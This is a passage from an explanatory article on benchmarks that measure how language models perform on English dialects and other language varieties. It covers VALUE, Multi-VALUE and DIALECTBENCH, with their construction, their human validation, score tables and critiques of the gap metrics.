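# Dialect robustness benchmarks for language models: VALUE, Multi-VALUE and DIALECTBENCH

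## What a dialect gap is, and how VALUE measured it for African American English

A dialect is a form of a language shared by a region or community, with its own vocabulary, pronunciation and grammar. The standard variety is also a dialect, the one that schools and publishers happen to use. Non-standard dialects have their own rules, so a sentence can be ungrammatical in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) just as it can in Standard American English (SAE). For example, AAVE speakers can leave out "are" in "We better than before", but they can drop "is" or "are" roughly only where SAE speakers could shorten it. SAE speakers don't shorten "I know how tall she is" to "I know how tall she's", and AAVE speakers keep the verb there too. Linguists call a systematic pattern like this a dialect feature.

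Language models learn from written text, and most written English is in or near the standard, partly because teachers and editors correct whatever is not. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) notes that AAVE, which some researchers call African American English or African American Language, remains scarce in training data. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired AAVE speakers to rewrite 1,216 reasoning problems. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, had an average perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, of 9.4 on the standard versions and 17.5 on the AAVE ones. The scarcity of AAVE in training data probably helps explain the difference.

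Unfamiliar wording does not always lead to wrong answers, so researchers measure its effect as a dialect gap, the difference between a model's score on standard text and its score on the same or comparable material in another variety. Using the same material is much better, because comparable texts can differ in more than dialect. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, a study of search systems, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) compared 647 real patients' questions that a classifier had labelled as AAVE with a similar number in standard English. But the two sets of patients had different complaints and described them at different lengths, so a lower score could just as easily come from the illness as from the dialect. The researchers therefore also added AAVE features to 4,999 standard English questions, keeping the medical content the same. The search systems ranked the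 right doctor's reply lower for AAVE in both comparisons, but only the second shows that the wording caused the difference.

This works only if the rewrite keeps the meaning, and annotators do not always agree on whether it has. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) describes a check in which three annotators, one of them GPT-4 Turbo, judged whether questions kept their meaning after being converted from SAE into AAVE and back. Their agreement was 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

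### Rewriting GLUE by rule

VALUE, the VernAcular Language Understanding Evaluation (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022), was the first benchmark to apply paired items to AAVE across a broad set of language tasks. It is built from GLUE, a collection of English test sets that was then the standard benchmark for language-understanding models. In most GLUE tasks, a model reads one or two sentences and picks a label. In SST-2, it classifies movie reviews as positive or negative. In MNLI, it reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). RTE is a much smaller test of entailment. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, in QQP whether two questions are duplicates, and in STS-B it rates how similar two sentences are. In CoLA, it judges whether a sentence is acceptable English. CoLA's labels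 encode standard grammar, so it distorts any average that includes it.

VALUE changes the sentences but keeps their labels. A program tags each word with its part of speech, identifies the sentence's grammatical structure, and then applies rules for 11 AAVE features that Ziems and colleagues drew from the linguistics literature. Each rule applies only under certain grammatical conditions.

An invented sentence, "There is a man who doesn't have a camera," shows how the rules work. The parser marks "there" as an expletive, a word that fills the subject slot without referring to anything, so the existential rule replaces it with "it" or "dey" with equal probability. Choosing "it" gives "It is a man who doesn't have a camera." The parser also finds that "who" introduces a relative clause, so another rule deletes it, giving "It is a man doesn't have a camera." Negative concord, the use of two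 negative words for a single negation, then changes "a camera" to "no camera" because "have" is negated and its object is an indefinite common noun. The inflection rule levels "doesn't" to "don't", which produces "It is a man don't have no camera." Negative concord would not apply if the object were "the camera" or "her camera", because AAVE speakers put the second negation only on indefinite nouns.

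Vocabulary needed a different method, since Ziems and colleagues knew of no comprehensive AAVE dictionary. They made one from TwitterAAE, a public collection of tweets. They trained word embeddings on it, which represent each word as a point in space so that words from similar contexts lie close together. Ten known pairs, such as the/tha and with/wit, gave them the average offset between a standard form and an AAVE form:

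$$c = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in S}(x_i - y_i)$$

Here $S$ is the list of known pairs, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the positions of the two words in a pair. The researchers then ranked other word pairs by how closely their offset pointed in the same direction as $c$. A cut-off left 2,460 pairs, and they removed by hand the pairs whose words differ in meaning, such as mom/gramps, which left 1,988. The program replaces every word it finds in the dictionary and picks at random where there are several variants, so "arguing" can become "beefin" or "arguin". In MNLI the dictionary altered 69% of the items, far more than any single grammar rule did.

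Ziems and colleagues also tried rewriting the text with STRAP, a model that paraphrases text from one style into another. Its output was more varied than that of the rules, but it sometimes invented details or left out important ones. In an entailment test, a lost detail can change the correct answer, so a model can be marked wrong for a correct response. Rules also let researchers switch on one dialect feature at a time, which the error analysis below depends on.

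### What the speakers in Atlanta changed

Rules from academic papers may still produce sentences that nobody would accept. Ziems and colleagues worked with DataWorks, a Georgia Tech initiative that involves people from under-represented and economically disadvantaged groups in research and data work. All the annotators were AAVE speakers from the Black community in Atlanta, and four of them helped design the questions.

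Speakers of African American English changed how the researchers validated VALUE. The researchers had planned to ask about "acceptability", the normal term in linguistics, but the word reminded the speakers of a long history of people telling them that their English was not proper. The new question was "Do the words and the order of the words make sense?" Early disagreements turned out to be mostly about social setting, since a sentence could be grammatical and still sound awkward in company. So the speakers helped write a separate ten-point scale, from "not very cool" to "cool", for how their community would receive a sentence. They disliked the spelling "dey" for "there are", and some proposed "dey're". They found the rule for constructions with the word "ass" sensitive, and the researchers left it out of the validation.

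Three speakers then judged each of 2,556 sentence pairs. The share of changes accepted by majority vote varied by feature, from 91.4% for existential "dey" and "it" to 97.9% for dropped possessive endings. When all three had to agree, the range was 57.9% to 85.3%, and relative clauses did nearly as badly as existentials. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was low at 0.26, though it tends to be low when almost every answer is "yes". But majority voting makes acceptance look higher. If each judge rejected one change in ten at random, a majority would still approve about 97% and all three about 73%, which is not far from what VALUE reports. The figures support the claim that most of the changes are passable AAVE, but they are less useful for identifying which sentences are bad. The judges saw only the output of the grammar rules, so these percentages do not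 cover the dictionary.

To make the test more reliable, the speakers then built a gold test set for VALUE, either confirming that a rewritten sentence was natural or writing their own version. The set has roughly 17,000 items across seven tasks. The speakers wrote about 5,300 of these, and the rest are synthetic sentences that they approved.

### The scores

Ziems and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters, and trained it separately for each task. In the table below, the first three columns of scores are for a model trained only on standard GLUE, and the last two are for a model trained on GLUE and its AAVE version together.

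| Task | SAE test | Synthetic AAVE | Gold AAVE | Joint training: synthetic AAVE | Joint training: gold AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.6 | 92.4 | 92.0 | 93.9 | 93.2 |
| QNLI | 92.8 | 91.4 | 91.2 | 92.3 | 92.0 |
| QQP | 90.9 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 90.1 | 89.8 |
| STS-B | 89.4 | 88.5 | 88.2 | 88.9 | 88.5 |
| MNLI | 83.6 | 82.8 | 82.1 | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| RTE | 66.4 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 69.1 | 67.6 |

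The model does slightly worse on synthetic AAVE, losing 2.2 points on sentiment (SST-2) and 0.8 on MNLI. VALUE's text gives the SST-2 drop as 1.5, but that figure compares the standard model with the jointly trained one on the AAVE test, so it is not the dialect gap. Vocabulary does not explain the whole gap, since the SST-2 score still fell to 93.2 when the researchers applied the grammar rules without the dictionary.

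The gold scores are slightly lower again, but the difference is unreliable. The gold set for SST-2 has only 592 sentences, so a score of 92% has a margin of error of about two points either way, and VALUE gives no standard-English score for the same sentences. On RTE, by contrast, the model does better in AAVE than in standard English. Ziems and colleagues attribute this to the task's small size, about 2,500 training examples compared with 100,000 for QNLI, and noise does seem the most likely explanation.

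Training on both varieties recovers much of the loss. On synthetic AAVE, it closes the MNLI gap completely and the SST-2 gap by about two thirds. On the gold SST-2 sentences, it recovers only 1.2 of 2.6 points, as one would expect if the model had partly learned quirks of the rules that generate the synthetic text, as well as the dialect. On Standard American English, the SST-2 score rises slightly to 94.8, and the largest loss on any task is 0.2 points.

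These results date from 2022 and come from one small model, trained separately for each task. They do not apply to the far larger general-purpose models people now use, and VALUE matters today mostly for its method.

### Flipped answers

Average scores do not show which features cause trouble. For that, Ziems and colleagues took the MNLI model that had trained on standard text, applied one rule $T$ at a time to the hypothesis, and counted how often a correct answer became a wrong one. This is a one-way flip rate:

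$$r_T = \frac{\left|\{(x^0,x^1)\in \mathcal{X}_T : f(x^0,\,T(x^1)) \neq y\}\right|}{|\mathcal{X}_T|}$$

The premise is $x^0$, the hypothesis $x^1$, the correct label $y$, and $f$ the model. The set $\mathcal{X}_T$ contains only the pairs that the rule changes and that the model answered correctly in SAE.

Negative concord flipped the model's answer on 6.88% of 625 items. Most of these errors were new contradictions, as if the model had read the second "no" as a further negation. The rate was 5.92% for dictionary words (4,902 items), 5.86% for dropped relative pronouns (324), 4.20% for dropped auxiliaries (1,477), and 2.88%, the lowest, for uninflected verbs (1,526). Negative inversion ("Can't nobody hear you") had the highest rate, 9.09%, but that was one error in only 11 items.

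These rates look much worse than a gap of 0.8 points on the same task. The main reason is arithmetic. A rewrite also turns some wrong answers into right ones, and the flip rate ignores them. Let $p$ be the share of items that a model gets right in SAE, $r$ the share of those that it loses in dialect, and $g$ the share of its former errors that it now gets right. Then

$$\text{net loss} = p\,r - (1-p)\,g$$

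The net loss can be zero or negative while $r$ is large, and $r$ itself can never fall below zero.

In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) report both the share of correct answers lost and the change in overall accuracy for the same questions. They rewrote the questions with *Multi-VALUE* (2022), which extended VALUE to fifty English dialects. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini correctly answered 71.5% of the SAE questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam over 57 subjects. In AAVE, it lost 7.7% of those correct answers, or about 5.5 points of overall accuracy. Its accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, so it must have gained roughly three points on questions it had got wrong in SAE. Google's small Gemma 2B lost 15.6% of its correct answers, yet its accuracy rose by 0.1 points.

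Pan and colleagues prefer the one-way figure because it singles out questions that a model can evidently answer in SAE. This has some merit, since one user's lucky answer doesn't help another user who gets a wrong one. But the figure also counts lucky guesses in SAE as questions the model can answer. Gemma 2B scored 34.1% on questions with four options, where blind guessing gives 25%, so many of its correct answers were probably luck, and any change of wording would change which questions it guessed correctly.

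### Would any paraphrase do the same?

A model that is nearly undecided between two answers may switch when a single synonym changes, so rewording every MNLI hypothesis in standard English would also produce a flip rate above zero. VALUE's error analysis does not test ordinary SAE paraphrases of the same 625 items, so it cannot show how much of the 6.88% is due to negative concord. Those paraphrases would also have to change about as much text as the dialect rule does. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), which compares models' reasoning across languages, includes an English paraphrase control and instructs the paraphraser to overlap as little as possible with the original, because without that instruction it repeats the question nearly word for word.

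In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) came close to running the missing experiment. They had two language models rewrite test items in AAVE and in several kinds of standard English, such as with synonyms or in a more formal style. Nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters then answered all the versions. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, the AAVE versions significantly changed accuracy for three models, the synonym versions for three and the formal versions for four. On a selection of MMLU subjects, the AAVE versions significantly changed accuracy for none and the synonym versions for two. Paraphrases written without style instructions had a significant effect on eight models on BBQ and one on MMLU, but that test pooled ten rewrites per item, compared with two for each other type, so it could detect smaller effects.

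AAVE appeared to be no worse than any other rewording, but the experiment was a weak test of dialect. GPT-4o, one of the two rewriting models, changed only about 5% of the text when it wrote AAVE, compared with 26% when it swapped synonyms. Where no rewrite passed the quality filter, the original sentence stayed in. None of the people who checked the samples had expertise in AAVE. Six of the nine models also scored between 23% and 28% on MMLU, about what guessing gives, so their scores had almost no room to fall.

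Lin and colleagues used text by AAVE speakers and a different control, adding misspellings to the standard problems until their perplexity passed that of the AAVE versions. The two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Phi-3-Medium, still did worse on AAVE than on misspelled text of similar perplexity. The smallest, Phi-3-Mini, did not clearly do so. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* found a similar pattern for stereotypes. Most models in that 2025 study linked dialect text with traits such as "careless" more strongly than they did standard text with half its words garbled.

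Translation can also distort a comparison. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), a model translated real AAVE tweets into SAE and then back into AAVE. Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the AAVE tweet and its SAE version the same sentiment label in 84.9% of cases. Agreement rose only to 86.6% among tweets that kept their label after the round trip and whose back-translation AAVE speakers found natural, so translation drift seems to explain little of the disagreement. None of these studies both compares speaker-checked AAVE with standard paraphrases that involve equally large edits and counts label changes in both directions.

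### Where VALUE departs from real speech

Ziems and colleagues acknowledge that the density of dialect features in VALUE may look exaggerated, because the program applies its rules almost wherever they fit, whereas real speakers choose when to use a feature depending on the company and the occasion. Counts in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) suggest that the exaggeration varies greatly by feature. In human tweets from TwitterAAE, "done" as a marker of completed action appears about 14 times per 10,000 sentences. VALUE's rule for "done" and "been" altered 9% of MNLI items and 36% of RTE items, which is far above the rate in the tweets, even allowing for the second marker and for items that contain several sentences. Negative concord appears about 515 times per 10,000 sentences in recorded interviews with AAVE speakers, and VALUE's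 rule altered a similar share of MNLI items, 4%.

Lin and colleagues found that VALUE does not show a worst case. When they added AAVE features to their problems by rule, as VALUE does, scores fell less than they did on the speakers' own rewrites, even at the highest density of features. The speakers had also changed whole phrases, such as writing "wrap it up" for "encode the answer", which grammar rules do not do.

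The rules also come from research on speech, since linguists have mostly studied dialects through live interviews. People who write in AAVE have their own spelling habits, as the argument over "dey" showed. Finally, every speaker who checked VALUE came from Atlanta, so we don't know whether speakers in Detroit or Oakland would have accepted the same sentences.

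## Multi-VALUE: fifty English dialects written by rule

VALUE covers only one dialect, but dialects share many features. Speakers of AAVE, Appalachian English and Singapore English can all say "it's a problem" where SAE has "there's a problem", so one rule can work for all three. Caleb Ziems and Diyi Yang, who had worked on VALUE, built *Multi-VALUE* on this idea with William Held and others. They wrote one rule for each feature and combined the rules differently for each of fifty dialects.

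The features came from eWAVE, the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English, in which 87 linguists recorded how common each of 235 grammatical features is in 75 varieties. Multi-VALUE has rules for 189 of them, which cover at least 80% of the features of every dialect it includes. It leaves out creoles, which speakers of other Englishes cannot easily follow. It has no dictionary like VALUE's, because vocabulary does not follow general rules and many dialects lack the written text needed to compile one. The output therefore has dialect grammar but mostly SAE vocabulary and spelling.

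The program applies each rule at a rate based on eWAVE's rating of the feature in that dialect. It uses pervasive or obligatory features every time they fit, rare features 30% of the time, and those in between 60% of the time. It never uses features that are absent or undocumented. These probabilities are rules of thumb rather than counts of real speech, and 30% is high for a rare feature. As Pan and colleagues note, Multi-VALUE gives uncommon features extra weight to make the test harder.

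### The "give" passive, step by step

In Singapore English, speakers can form a passive with "give". Take an invented SAE sentence, "The thief was caught by the police."

1. A parser looks for a passive verb with a subject and an agent, the person or thing that does the action. Here it finds "caught", "the thief" and "the police". In "The thief was caught" there is no agent, so the rule does not apply.
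2. The program keeps the subject: "The thief".
3. It adds the verb "give": "The thief give".
4. It adds the agent without "by": "The thief give the police".
5. It adds the main verb in its base form: "The thief give the police catch."

The police still catch the person in the converted sentence, so the answer to a question about it should not change. But a model that takes "give" as an ordinary verb will misidentify who did what. eWAVE rates the "give" passive as pervasive or obligatory in Singapore English and rare in the English of the Philippines and of Tristan da Cunha, an island in the South Atlantic. Multi-VALUE therefore converts every eligible passive in its Singapore English, about 30% in the other two, and none in the remaining dialects.

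### Who checked the sentences

The researchers recruited 72 dialect speakers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and used a short grammar quiz to confirm that they spoke the dialect they claimed. The speakers judged about 19,000 sentence pairs in ten dialects. They marked any highlighted change that seemed ungrammatical, and a majority vote decided each case. *Multi-VALUE* gives accuracies for the 92 rules that had at least five different sentences. Of these, 55 had perfect scores and 74 scored above 95%. The lowest accuracy was 81.8%, for "ain't" as the negative of "be".

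That leaves 97 rules with no published accuracy and 40 dialects with no speakers to check them. Of the 72 speakers, 29 spoke Chicano English, 13 colloquial American English and 11 Indian English. Only one spoke AAVE, and none spoke Singapore English. Each speaker saw only changes from their own dialect, so nobody checked the "give" passive. Speakers were also not asked whether the program had missed a feature, or whether anyone would use so many features in one sentence.

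Even accurate rules can produce many bad sentences when several apply at once. If each change is right 90% of the time, a sentence with four changes is entirely right only 66% of the time. Speakers who reviewed rewritten reading-comprehension questions accepted 82.7% of those in Chicano English but only 66.1% of those in Indian English, which has far more features to insert.

### Scores by dialect

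Those questions came from CoQA, in which a model reads a passage and answers a series of connected questions about it. The researchers rewrote the questions but left the passages in SAE, as if a dialect speaker were searching standard text. The scores below are F1 scores for RoBERTa-base, the same small model that VALUE tested. F1 measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. For the mixed training, the researchers combined the features of all the dialects into a single artificial dialect.

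| Test questions | Trained on SAE | Trained on mixed dialects | Trained on the test dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 81.8 | 80.6 | 81.8 |
| Chicano English | 81.5 | 80.5 | 81.5 |
| Appalachian English | 79.1 | 80.4 | 81.8 |
| AAVE | 76.6 | 80.0 | 81.1 |
| Indian English | 76.1 | 79.7 | 80.3 |
| Singapore English | 68.8 | 78.5 | 80.2 |

The loss in Singapore English is 13.0 points. *Multi-VALUE* reports it as 18.9% because its CoQA percentages divide the drop by the dialect score. Divided by the SAE score, a more natural baseline, the loss is 15.9%. The researchers suspect that much of the loss comes from dropped prepositions and from "one" replacing "that" or "who" in relative clauses. This is the most striking result in the table, but no speaker of Singapore English checked the rule-written dialect.

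The score for Chicano English fell by only 0.3 points, partly because the rules changed only 21.6% of its questions. If scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the loss on the changed ones was about 1.4 points. The rules changed 85% of the Indian English questions, and the same calculation gives a loss of 6.7 points on the changed ones.

Scores also fell on the other two tests. On Spider, where a model turns a question into an SQL database query, the largest model, T5-3b, produced the exact query 71.7% of the time in SAE, 62.9% in Indian English and 60.7% in Singapore English. Translation into German was scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and the larger NLLB model scored 42.6 from SAE and 25.3 from Singapore English.

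Training on mixed dialects raised RoBERTa's average CoQA score, which includes SAE, by 2.7 points, but lowered its SAE score by 1.2 points. Across the five dialects alone, the average gain was 3.4 points, but more than half of it came from Singapore English, and the Chicano English score fell by 1.0. The same rules also generated both the training data and the test. On Indian English questions that speakers had corrected, the gain was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 on the uncorrected versions. Later researchers used this kind of rule-generated text to train adapters, small modules added to a model whose weights stay fixed.

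### Does rule-made text predict the real thing?

The corrected questions are Multi-VALUE's main evidence that its synthetic dialect text is realistic. BERT, another small model, scored 70.8 on the synthetic Indian English questions and 72.3 on the corrected ones. RoBERTa scored 76.1 and 77.7. Both models did slightly worse on the synthetic text, which the researchers attribute to its higher density of dialect features. They conclude that synthetic scores are a lower bound on a model's performance in a dialect.

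But the gold questions began as machine output. Speakers saw only the questions that the rules had changed, and they could rephrase or remove a bad change. Removing a change moves the question back towards SAE, so it is not surprising that models did better on the gold questions. The comparison can show that the rules overdo some features, but it gives little evidence about the ones they miss, such as vocabulary, spelling and turns of phrase.

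ReDial, by Lin and colleagues, is a stronger test made up of 1,216 reasoning problems in both SAE and AAVE. The problems come from seven existing tests of coding, maths, logic and planning. Thirteen AAVE speakers rewrote the SAE text in AAVE, and those who worked on the coding problems had a background in computer science. The writers could add fillers but not change numbers, names or anything else the answer depended on. Another AAVE speaker checked that each problem sounded natural, and people who did not speak AAVE checked that it kept the essential information.

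The researchers tested 13 models in late 2024, with and without an instruction to think step by step. Without it, the models solved an average of 59.7% of the problems in SAE and 52.9% in AAVE. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | SAE (%) | AAVE (%) | Gap (points) | Gap with step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
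| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | 11.6 | 4.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.3 | 59.9 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.9 | 48.0 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 38.8 | 27.4 | 11.4 | 8.6 |

Every model except Llama-3-8B did significantly worse in AAVE. About 9 points of GPT-4o's 11.6-point gap come from the 240 planning problems, where its score fell from 78.3% in SAE to 31.2% in AAVE. Telling it to think step by step raised its AAVE planning score to 66.2% and made almost no difference in SAE. Perhaps GPT-4o wrote out its working unprompted when the question was in SAE but not when it was in AAVE. If so, much of the gap came from leaving out the working rather than from failing to understand the dialect.

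Lin and colleagues also tested five of the models on AAVE problems generated by Multi-VALUE's rules, to compare with the results on the speakers' text. Scores generally fell as the density of dialect features rose, but for every model except Phi-3-Mini, the smallest, they still fell less than on the speakers' text. A model's score on synthetic AAVE is therefore not a lower bound on its score on text from AAVE speakers.

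One possible reason is that rules built from speech have few places to apply in written prose. *Multi-VALUE*'s researchers suspected that their text had too many features, but *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026), a study of Korean dialects, found that its text had too few. Its rules came from recorded conversation, and in written-style sentences they could apply at only 22% to 62% of the real rate. Benchmark questions are also written prose, so something similar may happen in English.

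The speakers' rewrites in ReDial, though, change more than the dialect. They are also more casual than the originals. One logic problem that begins "Consider the following premises" in SAE begins "Aight, check this" in AAVE. The speakers also rephrased the instructions on how to format the answer. A model could lose points because of the informality, the extra words or the new instructions, and ReDial has no casual SAE version for comparison.

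At least one rewritten problem also seems to be faulty. Lin and colleagues quote it as an example of GPT-4o's confusion. It says that a man sells 4 fewer boxes of apple pie on Saturday than on Sunday, then that he sells 15 more on Sunday than on Saturday. GPT-4o pointed out the contradiction, and the researchers count this as a reasoning error, but GPT-4o was right. One faulty problem in 1,216 hardly matters, but this one passed all the checks, and nobody has published an estimate of how many others there are.

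Rule-made text avoids some of these difficulties, which is why Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) prefer it in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*. They examined a popular collection of AAVE tweets that crowdworkers had translated into SAE. The workers had instructions to correct punctuation and remove emoticons, but many also removed swear words, so a model that reacts badly to the AAVE version may be reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect. Harvey et al. instead used Multi-VALUE to test Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, and found that it gave worse answers to questions in several dialects, especially when the questions also contained typos.

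Rule-generated text is better for testing whether a particular grammatical feature causes errors. ReDial probably gives a better estimate of how well a model serves AAVE speakers. The performance gap it finds may come partly from casual style, but people who write to a chatbot in AAVE are often casual too. To separate the effects of dialect and style, researchers could ask SAE speakers to rewrite the same problems as casually as the AAVE speakers did.

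### How the choice of measure changes the result

Pan and colleagues used Multi-VALUE to rewrite three multiple-choice tests, MMLU, SciQ (school science) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google), in six dialects. They tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini. Singapore English generally caused the largest losses. But on MMLU, the size of the loss depends heavily on whether one measures accuracy or the one-way flip rate, which ignores wrong answers that become right.

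| Model | Accuracy in SAE (%) | Accuracy in Singapore English (%) | Correct SAE answers lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 34.1 | 34.1 | 21.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3 | 58.5 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.5 | 68.7 | 11.2 |

Gemma 2B is the only model whose accuracy Singapore English does not affect, but it is by far the worst on the one-way measure. It lost about 850 correct answers and gained about as many new ones, as one would expect from a model that is mostly guessing.

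The published accuracy figures can also mislead because they compare dialect accuracy on only the questions that the rules changed with SAE accuracy on the whole exam. On the 6,772 MMLU questions that the Chicano English rules changed, GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5% in SAE and 65.4% in Chicano English, a drop of only 1.1 points. The published figures imply a drop of 6.1 points, the largest for any of the six dialects, although Chicano English is the closest of them to SAE. The mismatch matters much less for Singapore English, where the rules changed nearly every question.

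Pan and colleagues also tested the rules one at a time and concluded that three explain most of the loss in several dialects: existential "it", "y'all" for "you", and leaving out "is" or "are" before a noun phrase ("Alpha emission a type of what?"). Each rule alone caused at least 45% of the full dialect's one-way loss, and between 64% and 85% in AAVE, Appalachian and Southern English.

However, those shares cover only the questions where each rule applies. "Y'all" applies to 1,377 of the roughly 32,700 questions and existential "it" to 1,629, so neither can explain most of the loss across the whole test. Dropping prepositions, a feature of Singapore English, lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, but it applies to 28,036 questions. As a result, about seven times as many correct answers were lost as with existential "it", which lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Changing "you" to "y'all" also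 flips most of the answers that a full rewrite flips, which is odd because "y'all" is easy to understand. Many of these answers were probably unstable and might have flipped after any small edit.

### Dialects written by language models

Because hand-written rules take a lot of work and miss much of how people talk, some researchers now have language models do the rewriting. For *EnDive*, Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave a model examples that native speakers had verified and had it translate existing tests into five dialects. All seven models they tested did worse on the dialect versions than in SAE. The researchers had discarded translations that were nearly identical to the original, which makes the test harder but also widens the gap beyond what it would be across all the questions.

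*Trans-EnV*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues, combined the two approaches. The researchers took features from eWAVE and had GPT-4 write instructions for each one. A second model applied the instructions, and a third checked that the meaning had survived. They produced versions of six tests in 38 varieties of English, 18 of them regional dialects and 20 the English of foreign learners. As human judges, they chose graduate students who knew grammar, not speakers of the dialects. Based on these students' judgements, the meaning checker's precision was 83.6%, so roughly one in six of the rewrites it approved had probably changed the meaning, and some of the measured gap must come from those rewrites.

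The headline result, a drop of up to 46.3 points, is for learner English rather than dialects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 91.1% to 44.8% accuracy, averaged over basic-level learners, on WinoGrande, where a model chooses which of two words fits a gap in a sentence. Random guessing would score 50%, so difficulty with learner English cannot fully explain the drop. Rewriting the sentences may have removed the clue that determines the answer, or the model may have refused to choose.

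The largest drop averaged over the 18 regional dialects was 12.5 points, also on WinoGrande. The strongest models lost little on the other benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average fell from 90.9% to 88.7% on MMLU and from 96.1% to 94.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In AAVE it scored 89.2% on MMLU and 95.0% on GSM8K. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't directly measure the stronger ones released in 2026.

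## DIALECTBENCH: 281 varieties in forty language clusters

Multi-VALUE's rules depend on a detailed atlas of English grammar, and few other languages have anything like it. For *DIALECTBENCH*, Faisal, Ahia and colleagues (2024) instead searched ten years of research papers and several online repositories for test sets in non-standard varieties, then combined what they found into one benchmark. It covers 281 varieties and ten tasks. Some are dialects, such as Egyptian Arabic, and some are closely related languages, such as Galician and Spanish. Others differ only in script or genre.

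DIALECTBENCH sorts its varieties into 40 clusters using Glottolog, a database that arranges the world's languages in family trees. Each cluster is one branch of a tree. Hindi and Fiji Hindi, for example, share a branch called Hindustani. One variety in each cluster, usually the one with the most data and the most speakers, serves as the baseline. The choice is sometimes odd because it depends on which varieties a test set contains. In topic classification, for example, Luxembourgish represents the High German cluster.

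Three of the ten tasks involve labelling words. In dependency parsing, a model identifies the word that each word in a sentence depends on. In part-of-speech tagging, it marks nouns, verbs and so on, and in named-entity recognition it finds the names of people, places and organisations. Four tasks involve classifying text by dialect, sentiment, topic or entailment. Two involve answering questions, one by multiple choice and the other by marking the answer in a passage (extractive question answering). The last is translation into English. Translation covers more than a hundred varieties, while sentiment analysis covers nine, all Arabic, and AAVE appears only in parsing.

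Faisal and colleagues tested two small multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, on everything except translation, for which they used two sizes of Meta's NLLB. They also prompted Mistral 7B, a general-purpose language model, on sentiment analysis and extractive question answering. They avoided testing large models more fully, partly because the public test sets may have been in those models' training data. Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2025) later found in *Testing the Boundaries of LLMs* that large models did well on reading comprehension in dialects but had trouble following complex instructions for part-of-speech tagging. Small changes to the prompt could also change the scores considerably.

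### The gap as a percentage

*DIALECTBENCH* reports gaps as a share of the baseline score:

$$G_t(u,v) = \frac{S_t(u) - S_t(v)}{S_t(u)}$$

Here $S_t(v)$ is the score of a model trained on variety $t$ and tested on variety $v$, and $u$ is the baseline. A positive gap means the model does worse on $v$.

The researchers used the formula for three comparisons. First, they trained a model on English examples of a task, tested it on other varieties without further training (a zero-shot test), and compared each score with the English one. Second, they compared each zero-shot score with that of its cluster's representative. Third, they fine-tuned the models on data from the variety itself or a close relative, and again compared the results with the representative's score. The table gives the average gap over clusters, in per cent.

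| Task | Zero-shot, compared with English | Zero-shot, compared with representative | Fine-tuned, compared with representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency parsing | 34.0 | 15.7 | 26.4 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 27.4 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| Named-entity recognition | 31.7 | 22.3 | −28.6 |
| Topic classification | 22.4 | 12.5 | −1.9 |

In the English cluster, for example, mBERT trained to parse standard English attached 91.55% of words correctly in standard English, 69.88% in Singlish (colloquial Singapore English) and 50.53% in AAVE. The gap for Singlish is (91.55 − 69.88) / 91.55, or 23.7%, and the gap for AAVE is 44.8%. The cluster's gap is the average of the two, 34.2%.

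The formula works badly when the baseline score is close to zero. Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany, has two varieties in the named-entity test. With English training alone, mBERT scored 71.0 on Lower Sorbian and 65.4 on Upper Sorbian. After fine-tuning on Upper Sorbian data, those scores fell to 3.03 and 38.20, so the fine-tuning had plainly gone wrong. But because Lower Sorbian is the representative variety, the formula divides the 35-point difference by 3.03. The published gap is therefore −1162.7%, which wrongly suggests that the model handles Upper Sorbian very well.

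That one value pulls the average for named-entity recognition down to −28.6%. Without Sorbian, the average over the other 21 clusters is about +25%, and the median cluster is also at about 25%. Topic classification has the same problem, with a gap of −61.3% for the Kurdish cluster because the representative scored only 10.5. A gap can never exceed 100% but has no lower limit, so a failed baseline can lower an average much more than a failed dialect can raise it. Measuring the gap in points would avoid this problem, but a fall from 90 to 80 would then count the same as one from 20 to 10.

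### Low scores, and a gap that grew with training

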